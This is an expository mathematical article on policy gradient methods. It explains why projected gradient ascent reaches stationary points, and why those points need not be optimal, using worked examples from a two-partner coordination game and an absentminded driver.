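# Gradient ascent on policies: convergence to stationary points and what it does not guarantee

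## Policies as points in a product of simplices

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect reward. Policy gradient methods do this by improving a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation that can arise. They start from some policy and repeatedly make the small change in the probabilities that raises the expected reward fastest, until further changes achieve almost nothing. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods as standard practice in a growing number of domains and attribute the long lack of theory to the "notorious nonconcavity" of the function that the methods maximise. When a function is nonconcave, an algorithm that only moves uphill can stop at a point below the maximum.

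### The set of all policies

A probability distribution over a finite list of actions is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex. With two actions it is a line segment, because one number fixes the other. With three it is a filled triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. The distribution (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a point inside the triangle, while (1, 0, 0), which puts all the probability on the first action, is a corner.

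A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each situation, so the set of all policies is a product of simplices, one for each situation. With two situations and two actions in each, this set is a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of taking the first action in each situation. Adding a third situation with two actions makes it a cube. The corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of situations, and ten situations with four actions each give 4¹⁰ corners, a little over a million.

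This set is compact. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (Light, 2024) recalls that, for subsets of Euclidean space, compact means closed and bounded. The set is bounded because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. It is closed because the entries of a limit of distributions are still non-negative and still sum to one. The policies that give every action a strictly positive probability do not form a closed set, since the distributions (1/n, 1 − 1/n) with n ≥ 2 converge to (0, 1), which gives the first action probability zero. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so a best policy exists.

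The set is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two policies stays inside it. For example, the midpoint of the distributions (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) is (0.4, 0.6), which is also a distribution. Taking the midpoint of two policies in every situation therefore gives another policy, and the same is true of any other point on the line between them.

### Decision processes and their values

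The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions. Each pair of a state and an action has a reward and a set of probabilities for the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

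*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a process small enough to work out by hand. In state 1, going up ends the process without a reward and going right leads to state 2. In state 2, going up pays a reward and ends the process, while going right ends it without one. Let the reward be 1 and γ be 0.9. Let p be the probability of going right in state 1 and q the probability of going up in state 2. The example policy has p = q = 0.5.

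The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here V(2) = q = 0.5 and V(1) = γpq = 0.225. The objective, the quantity to maximise, is the value averaged over the possible starting states. This process always starts in state 1, so the objective is V(1). Its maximum is 0.9, at the policy that goes right and then up. Every finite process of this kind has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

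The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In state 1, going right has Q = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and going up has Q = 0. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In state 1 the advantage is +0.225 for right and −0.225 for up, and in state 2 it is −0.5 for right and +0.5 for up.

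One more quantity records where the policy spends its time. The discounted state visitation distribution is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

The process is in state 1 only at time 0, so d(1) = 0.1. It is in state 2 at time 1 with probability 0.5, so d(2) = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. The end states account for the remaining 0.855.

### Two ways to write a policy, two gradients

The gradient is the list of the objective's rates of change, one for each parameter, and it depends on what the parameters are. In the direct parameterisation they are the action probabilities themselves, and Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient as

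∂V/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Extra probability on an action pays in proportion to how often the state comes up and how much the action is worth there. In the small process the formula gives 0.45 for going right in state 1 and 0.45 for going up in state 2. The other two entries are zero.

A plain step along this gradient leaves the set of policies. With a step size of 0.2, the probabilities of right and up in state 1 go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.59, 0.5), which add up to 1.09. As *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out, the direct parameterisation needs a way to keep the numbers non-negative and normalised. The usual one is projection, which moves to the nearest allowed point. Here it subtracts 0.045 from both entries, giving (0.545, 0.455). If the subtraction would make an entry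 negative, projection sets that entry to zero, and the policy lands on the boundary of the simplex. This procedure is called projected gradient ascent. Chi and colleagues list two drawbacks of the projection: it adds some computation to every step, and it combines badly with function approximation, in which a model with fewer parameters than there are states and actions represents the policy.

The softmax parameterisation avoids projection. It gives each action in each state a score θ(s, a), which can be any real number, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). Scores of ln 3 and 0 yield probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Every list of scores is a valid policy, so a gradient step can go anywhere. The gradient becomes

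∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

For going right in state 1, this is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.225 / 0.1 = 0.1125. The advantage replaces Q because raising one action's score lowers the probabilities of all the others, so only the difference between the action's value and the average matters. The factor π(a|s) is also new and makes the gradient small for actions the policy rarely takes, however good they are.

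Dropping the constraint makes the parameter space unbounded, and no finite scores produce a probability of exactly one. With two actions, a probability of 0.99 requires one score to exceed the other by about 4.6, and 0.9999 requires a gap of about 9.2. When the best policy is deterministic, as Agarwal and colleagues note, gradient ascent can approach it only by sending the scores to infinity. The compactness argument that guarantees a best point for the probabilities therefore does not apply to the scores.

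### Smoothness, concavity and stationary points

A function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

The function x² is 2-smooth, but |x| is not L-smooth for any L because its slope jumps at zero. If a function is L-smooth, we can use its slope at a point to roughly predict the effect of a short enough step. The larger L is, the shorter the step has to be.

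A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. In symbols, f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1. A global maximum is an allowed point with the highest value, and a local maximum is an allowed point with the highest value among those near it. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, because if a higher point existed anywhere, the function would increase immediately along the straight path towards it.

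A stationary point is an allowed point from which no allowed direction improves the function to first order. In the interior of the set, this means the gradient is zero. Local maxima, interior minima and saddle points are all stationary. At a saddle point, the function rises in some directions and falls in others, as x² − y² does at the origin.

On the boundary the gradient need not vanish. Take the curve f(x) = (x − 0.4)² on the interval from 0 to 1:

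| x | f(x) | Slope | Stationarity gap | What the point is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.8 | 0 | local maximum |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.06 | not stationary |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | global minimum |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.18 | not stationary |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0 | global maximum |

At x = 0, the left end of the interval, the slope is −0.8, so any small move within the interval lowers the value. The point is therefore stationary even though its gradient is far from zero. Projected gradient ascent with small steps ends there from any start below 0.4, and the value there is less than half the value at the other end.

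The fourth column measures how far a point is from being stationary. The stationarity gap at x is the largest first-order improvement available by moving towards any allowed point y:

gap(x) = max over allowed y of ∇f(x) · (y − x).

At 0.3 the best target is 0, and the gap is −0.2 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.06. The gap is never negative, is zero exactly at the stationary points, and serves the same purpose as the gradient's length in unconstrained problems. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, uses the same gap for minimisation. Agarwal and colleagues use a variant that allows only moves of length one or less and is zero at the same points.

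For policies in the direct parameterisation the maximum is easy to find. The best target puts all the probability in each state on the action with the highest advantage, so

gap = Σₛ d(s) maxₐ A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The policy with p = q = 0.5 has a gap of (0.1 × 0.225 + 0.045 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.45, but its shortfall from the best policy is 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675. If the objective were concave, the gap would be at least as large as the shortfall.

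### Why expected reward is smooth but usually not concave

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove that expected discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The denominator is a determinant that stays away from zero as long as γ is below 1, so the ratio is smooth everywhere on the product of simplices. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with |A| actions, the objective in the direct parameterisation is L-smooth with L = 2γ|A|/(1 − γ)³. For two actions and γ = 0.9, L is 3,600.

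Such a large constant partly reflects how fast the slope of the value can change with the policy. Consider a process with one state, where staying earns a reward of 1 and leaving ends the process. If x is the probability of staying, the value satisfies V = x(1 + γV), so V = x/(1 − γx). At γ = 0.9, the slope of V rises from 1 at x = 0 to 100 at x = 1, and near x = 1 the slope changes at a rate of 1,800 per unit of x.

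Concavity fails because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. Agarwal and colleagues show this with the two-state process, leaving the discount out, so that the value is pq times the reward r. They compare three policies:

- p = q = 3/4, with value 9/16 of r;
- p = q = 1/4, with value 1/16 of r;
- p = q = 1/2, with value 1/4 of r.

The third policy lies halfway between the other two. Its value is 4/16, but a concave function would give it at least the average of their values, which is 5/16. The value is therefore not concave in either parameterisation, since the third policy is the midpoint in both. The probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 average to 1/2, and the corresponding score differences, ln 3 and −ln 3, average to zero, which also gives a probability of 1/2.

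The halfway policy does worse than tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen original policy to the end, which earns exactly the average of the two, 5/16. The halfway policy randomizes separately in each state, so it often makes the right choice in one state but loses the benefit by making the wrong choice in the other.

Whether expected reward is concave depends on the coordinates. Müller and Montúfar note that it is a linear function of the state-action frequencies, the discounted shares of time that the process spends in each state taking each action. The curvature comes only from converting the policy's probabilities to these frequencies. A lack of concavity also does not by itself create bad stationary points. For example, the one-state function x/(1 − γx) is nowhere concave, but it increases throughout, and its only stationary point is the best policy.

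Adding a penalty or a bonus to the objective does not usually restore concavity. Chi and colleagues remark that a common bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, would need an unreasonably large weight to make the objective concave. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that the objective for softmax policies is also not globally concave with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

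### What convergence guarantees

When the objective is smooth, gradient ascent on a product of simplices with exact gradients and small enough steps drives the stationarity gap to zero. Agarwal and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point the "folklore guarantee" of policy gradient methods. This guarantee concerns the slope where the ascent stops, and a small gradient "does not certify a good policy," as Jamieson writes in the lecture slides *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) states that the gap is, in general, a local property with no relation to the distance from the global optimum. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) notes that smoothness alone bounds only the size of the gradient, and that suboptimal stationary points can remain when the method searches only some of the possible policies.

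In the two-state process, the policy that goes up in state 1 and right in state 2 makes the wrong choice in both states. It never reaches state 2, so changing the action there gains nothing. Going right in state 1 gains nothing either, because the policy would then make the wrong choice in state 2 and lose the reward. All four entries of the gradient are therefore zero, and so is the gap. Projected gradient ascent started at this policy stays there, with a value of 0 when the best possible value is 0.9. From every other starting policy in the same square, it climbs to the best one.

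Gradient ascent converges in both outcomes. How useful this is for finding a good policy depends on the decision problem, which determines which policies are stationary points and whether the ascent gets near a good one in a practical number of steps.

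## Two partners with a common payoff: why small exact steps reach a stationary point

In the two-state process, projected gradient ascent failed from only one starting policy, but with two agents who each make a single choice, it can fail from a whole region of starting policies. This game is also small enough that we can check the convergence proof against actual numbers.

Two agents each choose between actions a and b without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and 0 if they choose differently. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use this game to show how multi-agent reinforcement learning (the MARL of the title) can settle on the worse agreement. If p and q are the probabilities with which the first and second agent choose a, the objective is

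f(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The policies form a square. The best corner is (1, 1), where both agents always choose a and the objective is 2. The objective is 1 at (0, 0), where both always choose b, and 0 at the other two corners.

### One step of the ascent

The direct parameterisation has four coordinates, p and 1 − p for the first agent and q and 1 − q for the second. The first agent's slopes are 2q for action a and 1 − q for action b, and the second agent's are 2p and 1 − p. Each slope is one of the partner's probabilities times 2 or 1, so moving the policy changes the gradient by at most twice the distance moved. The objective is therefore L-smooth with L = 2.

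A step of size η adds 2ηq to the first agent's probability of a and η(1 − q) to its probability of b. Projection then subtracts the same amount from both so that they add up to one again, which leaves p changed by half the difference. The two agents move at the same time:

p → p + η(3q − 1)/2,  q → q + η(3p − 1)/2.

Projection clips results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The first agent moves towards a when its partner chooses a more than a third of the time, and towards b when the partner does so less often.

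### The theorem and its proof

Let f be L-smooth on a compact convex set, with maximum f\* on that set and value f₀ at the starting point. Run projected gradient ascent with exact gradients and a fixed step size η of at most 1/L. Then:

- the objective never decreases;
- at least one of the first T steps has a length, divided by η, of at most √(2(f\* − f₀)/(ηT));
- every limit point of the sequence is stationary.

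The proof needs one inequality from smoothness and one from projection. Write x for the current point, g for the gradient there and x⁺ for the next point. Smoothness gives a quadratic lower bound on the value at any allowed point y:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + g · (y − x) − (L/2)‖y − x‖².

The set is convex, so the straight path from x to y stays inside it. The gradient at a fraction s of the way along this path differs from g by at most Ls‖y − x‖, so f changes there at a rate of at least g · (y − x) − Ls‖y − x‖². Integrating this rate from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the bound, with the factor 1/2 coming from the integral of s.

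For the second inequality, let z = x + ηg be the point before projection. Since x⁺ is the allowed point nearest to z,

(z − x⁺) · (y − x⁺) ≤ 0 for every allowed y.

If this product were positive for some y, a short move from x⁺ towards y would lead closer to z, and x⁺ would not be the nearest point. Setting y = x and rearranging gives

g · (x⁺ − x) ≥ ‖x⁺ − x‖²/η.

Now put y = x⁺ in the quadratic bound and use this inequality for the middle term:

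f(x⁺) − f(x) ≥ (1/η − L/2)‖x⁺ − x‖² ≥ ‖x⁺ − x‖²/(2η).

The last part holds because η ≤ 1/L makes L/2 at most 1/(2η). So every step raises the objective unless it has length zero.

Let v = (x⁺ − x)/η, the projected step divided by η. When the projection changes nothing, v is simply the gradient. In terms of v, each step raises the objective by at least (η/2)‖v‖². Over T steps the total rise is at most f\* − f₀, so

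(η/2)(‖v₀‖² + ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_{T−1}‖²) ≤ f\* − f₀.

The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so the smallest ‖v‖² is at most 2(f\* − f₀)/(ηT). Taking the square root gives the stated bound. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) uses the same argument with η = 1/L.

Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Because the bound covers the worst case, it can be far too pessimistic. In the game, starting from (0.5, 0.5) with η = 1/2, the bound is √(5/T), or 0.22 after 100 steps, although the ascent reaches its final policy after three steps. For the two-state process, the general formula gave L = 3,600. With η = 1/3,600 and a start at p = q = 0.5, the bound takes 48.6 million steps to fall to 0.01.

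### From short steps to a small stationarity gap

A short projected step shows that the next policy is nearly stationary. Dividing the projection inequality by η gives g · (y − x⁺) ≤ v · (y − x⁺). The gradient at x⁺ differs from g by at most Lη‖v‖, which is at most ‖v‖. If D is the largest distance between two allowed points, it follows that

gap(x⁺) ≤ 2D‖v‖.

For n simplices with at least two actions each, D is √(2n). In this two-player game D is 2, so the gap is at most 4‖v‖. The smallest gap found in T steps therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

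The gap also tends to zero along the whole sequence. The sum of all the ‖v‖² stays below 2(f\* − f₀)/η however long the ascent runs, so its terms tend to zero. The proof gives no rate for this convergence, because longer steps may follow an early short one.

### What compactness supplies

The proof uses compactness twice. First, it guarantees that the continuous objective has a maximum, so the total rise is finite. Second, it guarantees that the sequence of policies has limit points, meaning points that some subsequence approaches. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, and Light both state the theorem in terms of limit points.

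A limit point x is stationary because the projected step from x has length zero. This follows because some subsequence approaches x, the steps shrink to zero, and the projected step depends continuously on its starting point. Setting x⁺ = x in the projection inequality then gives g · (y − x) ≤ 0 for every allowed y, which is the definition of a stationary point.

With the unbounded softmax scores, the gradient still tends to zero under small enough steps, but the scores need not have a limit point.

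### Limit points and convergence

A sequence can have many limit points, in which case it does not converge. The theorem does not rule this out, because it bounds the sum of the squared step lengths, not the total distance travelled. If the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the squared lengths add up to about 1.64, but the lengths themselves add up to infinity. On some infinitely differentiable functions, a ridge spirals towards a ring of stationary points, and the path of steepest ascent follows the ridge round forever. Every point of the ring is then a limit point, so the path does not converge, even though the function's values along it do.

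The two-partner game has only three stationary points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Because these points are separate, ever-shorter steps cannot keep moving between them, so the sequence converges. In larger problems, stationary points often fill line segments. For example, if the best policy never visits some state, the action it assigns there does not affect the objective, so every choice of that action gives a best policy.

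The Łojasiewicz inequality rules out endless wandering in such cases. Near a stationary point x\*, it requires that

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ m |f(x) − f(x\*)|ᵃ,

for some m > 0 and some exponent a with 0 ≤ a < 1. This limits how flat the function can be while its value still differs from f(x\*). The function −x² satisfies it at zero with a = 1/2, and −x⁴ with a = 3/4. The function −exp(−1/x²), with value 0 at zero, is so flat there that no exponent below 1 works. Polynomials always satisfy the inequality, as do all other analytic functions, meaning those that equal a power series near each point.

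The argument is shortest without constraints, when a step of length ℓ is η times the gradient. Let r be the rise in value that still remains. The ascent inequality says that the step lowers r by at least ℓ²/(2η), which equals ℓ‖∇f‖/2 and is therefore at least ℓmrᵃ/2. It follows that r¹⁻ᵃ falls by at least (1 − a)mℓ/2. Since r¹⁻ᵃ cannot fall below zero, the total distance still to travel is at most

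2r¹⁻ᵃ / ((1 − a)m).

Once the sequence is close enough to x\*, this bound also ensures that it stays in the region where the inequality holds. A sequence that travels a finite total distance converges to a single point.

Łojasiewicz proved in the early 1980s that bounded gradient paths of analytic functions converge. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, extended this result from continuous paths to algorithms that move in steps. Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2013), in *Convergence of descent methods for semi-algebraic and tame problems*, cover a wider class of methods, including projected gradient steps. A set is semi-algebraic if it can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and a function is semi-algebraic if its graph is such a set. As *Non-Convex Split Feasibility Problems* (2020)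 summarises this theory, a bounded sequence with suitable descent properties converges when the objective is semi-algebraic, and semi-algebraic constraints can be built into the objective.

Products of simplices, polynomials and ratios of polynomials are all semi-algebraic, so the result covers both the two-partner game and expected discounted reward in the direct parameterisation. In both cases the policies converge, not only their values.

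The speed of convergence depends on the exponent a. For unconstrained gradient descent, *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that the distance to the limit shrinks geometrically when a is positive and at most 1/2. For larger a, the paper's bound on that distance after k steps is proportional to k^(−(1−a)/(2a−1)). With a = 3/4 this is 1/√k, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

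### Two starts and two outcomes

With η = 1/2, the largest step size the theorem allows here, each step adds (3q − 1)/4 to p and (3p − 1)/4 to q. The table shows the ascent from two starting policies.

| Step | p | q | Objective | Rise in this step | Rise guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.68 | | |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.862 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
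| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | | |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.922 | 0.172 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 1.448 | 0.526 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.552 | 0.098 |

Both runs are consistent with the theorem. The objective rises at every step by more than the guaranteed amount, and the final policy is exactly stationary. But the first run ends with half the payoff of the second.

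The update rule makes the line p + q = 2/3 the boundary between the two outcomes. Without clipping, each step multiplies p + q − 2/3 by 7/4 and p − q by 1/4, so the sum moves away from 2/3 while the difference shrinks. Clipping never moves a policy across this line. If it sets one probability to 0, the other ends up below 1/3, and if it sets one to 1, the sum is at least 1.

Every start with p + q below 2/3 therefore ends at (0, 0), and every start with p + q above 2/3 ends at (1, 1). The basin of attraction of (0, 0) is a right triangle with legs of length 2/3, so its area is 2/9. If the starting values of p and q are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the ascent ends at (0, 0), the worse policy, with probability 2/9, or about 22%.

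On the line itself, the difference shrinks by a factor of four at each step and the policy converges to (1/3, 1/3), where the objective is 2/3. With u = p − 1/3 and v = q − 1/3, the objective is exactly 2/3 + 3uv. From this point, the objective rises if both probabilities increase or both decrease, and falls if one increases and the other decreases, so the point is a saddle.

If the better agreement has payoff r ≥ 1 instead of 2, the worse agreement's basin has area 2/(r + 1)² for steps up to 1/r. At r = 1 the two agreements are equally good and each attracts half of the square. At r = 9 only 2% of starting points lead to (0, 0), but the payoff there is one ninth of the maximum.

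A small chance of failure in each game can make at least one failure likely across many games. Suppose twenty pairs play the original game and the objective is the sum of their payoffs. The ascent runs separately for each pair, so a random start leads all twenty to the better agreement with probability (7/9)²⁰, less than 1%. The expected total is still about 35.6 out of a possible 40, because most pairs succeed.

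### When the steps are too long

The ascent inequality contains the factor 1/η − L/2, which is positive for every η below 2/L. In the game, the proof therefore guarantees that the objective rises for step sizes below 1, but gives no guarantee above 1. The rate in the theorem assumes a step size of at most 1/2.

At η = 2 the method can cycle forever without improving the objective. From (0, 1), where the first agent always chooses b and the second always chooses a, the update gives p = 0 + 2(3 − 1)/2 = 2, which projection clips to 1, and q = 1 + 2(0 − 1)/2 = 0, so the new policy is (1, 0). By symmetry, the next step returns to (0, 1). The objective is 0 at both policies. Larger steps produce the same cycle because clipping removes the excess.

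Each agent responds correctly to its partner's old choice, but both respond at once. With η = 1/2, the agents move from the same start through (0.5, 0.75) and (0.8125, 0.875) to (1, 1). Taking turns also breaks the cycle, even at η = 2, because once the first agent switches to a, the second has no reason to leave it. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (2008) proves convergence to a stationary point for a related method that updates two blocks of variables in turn, under a generalised form of the Łojasiewicz inequality.

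### Why almost no start leads to the saddle

The starts that lead to (1/3, 1/3) form a line, which has no area, so a random start has probability zero of lying on it. Lee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for gradient methods without constraints. Stated for ascent, it requires the following:

- the function is twice continuously differentiable and L-smooth;
- the step size is constant and below 1/L;
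- the start comes from a distribution with a density, which gives every set of zero volume probability zero;
- the stationary point is a strict saddle, meaning that the function curves upwards in at least one direction there.

Under these conditions, gradient ascent converges to that saddle with probability zero. If there are at most countably many saddles, all of them strict, and the sequence converges, then its limit is a local maximum with probability one.

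As in the game, each step near a saddle multiplies the distance from it by more than one in the directions where the function curves upwards. A sequence can approach the saddle only from a thin set of points that avoids those directions, such as a curve in the plane, and this set has zero volume. When the step size is below 1/L, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the points that reach the thin set after any given number of steps also have zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps still has zero volume.

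Later work relaxed several of the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows stationary points that are not isolated, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other algorithms, including mirror descent and methods that update one block of variables at a time. Adding noise is another way to leave saddles.

Projection can undo the guarantee. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) gives the example of minimising −xy exp(−x² − y²) + y²/2 subject to x + y ≤ 0. The origin is a strict saddle, because the function decreases from there in the direction (−1, −1). Yet for any constant step size below 2/3, projected gradient descent converges to the origin from every start in some small square near (0.5, −0.5). The points land on the boundary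 line x + y = 0 and move along it to the origin. Each step along the way pushes them against the boundary, so they never make the small move into the interior that would let them leave the saddle.

A product of simplices has such boundaries, so the unconstrained theorem does not automatically apply to projected gradient ascent on policies. In the two-partner game, the saddle is in the interior, and the calculation above shows directly that only a line of starts leads to it. For constrained problems in general, *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2018) adds a second stage to the algorithm. When the ordinary steps have almost stopped, this stage uses second derivatives to look for an allowed direction of improvement. This search is computationally hard for some constraints.

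These results don't rule out convergence to the worse agreement, (0, 0), because it is a strict local maximum, not a saddle. Both slopes there are −1, so any small allowed move lowers the objective. When p and q are both below 1/3, each step lowers both probabilities until they reach zero. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, show that for analytic functions without constraints, a gradient path that starts close enough to a point stays near it exactly when the point is a local optimum, even if there are better optima elsewhere.

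### Stationary points as Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the two-partner game, the equilibria are the three stationary points. At (0, 0), an agent that switches to a gets 0 instead of 1. At (1, 1), an agent that switches to b gets 0 instead of 2. At (1/3, 1/3), a and b both earn 2/3 against the partner's mixture, so neither agent can change the payoff by changing its strategy alone.

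The match is exact because the objective is linear in each agent's own probabilities when the partner's are fixed, so the first-order improvement from changing one agent's strategy is the whole improvement. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies a different update rule, but it writes the stationarity gap on a product of simplices as a sum with one term per simplex. In a game with a common payoff, each term is the most that one agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, so if the gap is ε, no agent can gain more than ε alone. At (0.2, 0.3), the first agent could gain 0.02 and the second 0.12 by switching to b, so the gap is 0.14.

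The same holds in potential games, where the players' payoffs may differ, but when one player alone changes its policy, a common function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The stationary points of gradient ascent on that function are the Nash equilibria.

A policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being good for the group, since the definition covers only changes by one agent at a time. From (0, 0), both agents would gain by switching to a together. If each instead tries a independently with probability 0.1, both choose a 1% of the time and they choose differently 18% of the time, so the objective falls from 1 to 0.83.

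A single controller that chooses a probability for each of the four pairs of actions does not have this problem. Moving a probability of 0.1 directly from (b, b) to (a, a) raises the objective to 1.1. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the objective is linear in these four probabilities, so the worse local maximum disappears. It exists in the original game only because the agents randomize independently.

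A stationary point may not be a Nash equilibrium when an agent acts repeatedly without seeing the state. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent moves left or right among three hidden states and earns a reward in the two outer ones. Choosing each direction half the time is a stationary point, with an average reward of 2/3 per step. Choosing left a quarter of the time earns 10/13, or about 0.77, so the agent could gain by making a larger change to its own policy even though the gradient is zero. The average reward is not linear in the probability of choosing left, because that probability applies in every hidden state and also affects how often each state occurs.

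### Two agents with lasting states

The two-partner game is over after one choice. Zhang and colleagues also construct an example in which two agents act indefinitely and maximise their average total reward per step. Each agent is in one of three states, A, B or C, and its action matters only in A:

- In A, action b earns 1 and almost always keeps the agent there. Action a earns nothing and moves the agent to B with probability 0.99.
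- In B, an agent earns nothing. If its partner is also in B, it moves to C with probability 0.9. Otherwise it stays in B with probability 0.9 and returns to A with probability 0.1.
- In C, an agent earns 10 per step. It returns to A with probability 0.9.

Both agents do best by leaving A, meeting in B and moving on to C. Their total reward averages about 6.18 per step if they always choose a, and about 1.87 if they always choose b.

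Near the policy of always choosing b, however, the gradient points away from the better policy. An agent that chooses action a slightly more often gives up its reward of 1 and usually waits in B for a partner who does not come, because the partner rarely leaves A. The chance that both leave at about the same time grows with the product of two small probabilities. When both agents always choose b, the slope of the average reward with respect to each agent's probability of choosing a is about −4.69.

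Zhang and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient is drawn to this corner. Let p be one agent's probability of choosing a in A. Under gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, the score of a minus the score of b changes at the rate

2p(1 − p) × (slope of the objective in p).

By continuity, the slope stays negative for both agents in some small square around the corner. If the policy starts inside this square with both probabilities p positive, both fall, so the policy never leaves the square. Neither probability can level off at a positive value, because that agent's score difference would then keep falling at a rate bounded away from zero. Both probabilities therefore tend to zero, the gap between the scores of a and b grows without bound, and the average reward approaches 1.87.

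The steps in the proof are infinitely small, so the failure does not come from steps that are too long. It does not come from unvisited states either, because every softmax policy in the example reaches every combination of states repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues show that adding a large enough bonus for randomness to the objective removes the worse local maxima. The bonus is each agent's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, multiplied by a weight large enough to outweigh the curvature of the original objective. In the two-partner game, a weight of 3/4 per agent is enough to make the combined objective concave. Its maximum is at p = q ≈ 0.91, where the payoff without the bonus is about 1.66. This is more than the 1 the agents earn at the worse agreement, but less than the 2 they could earn without randomizing.

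## A forgetful decision maker: stationary points that are not the best policy

The two partners face the same problem as a single agent that chooses twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. This agent also sets two separate probabilities, so it has the same objective, including the poor local maximum at (0, 0). Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists settings where it arises, including teams that cannot communicate and AI systems that must not keep sensitive data.

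If the agent also cannot tell whether it is making its first or second choice, it has to use one probability c for both, and the objective becomes 3c² − 2c + 1. Gradient ascent from any c below 1/3 ends at c = 0, where the payoff is 1, while c = 1 gives 2. A uniformly random start leads there with probability 1/3, compared with 2/9 for the two partners.

An information set is a group of moments that the agent cannot tell apart, and a policy has one probability distribution over actions for each information set. The set of policies is therefore still a product of simplices. An agent is absentminded if it can pass through the same information set more than once in a single run.

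### A driver who cannot count exits

The standard example of absentmindedness is a driver on a motorway with identical exits. In a version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use, there are three exits, and the driver never remembers how many have gone by. Leaving at the third exit pays 10, driving past all three pays 1, and leaving at the first or second pays nothing. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is

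U(c) = 10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³.

Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. The slope, 20c − 27c², is zero at c = 20/27, or about 0.74, where the payoff reaches its maximum of about 1.83. The best policy is therefore random, while a fully observed decision process always has a deterministic best policy.

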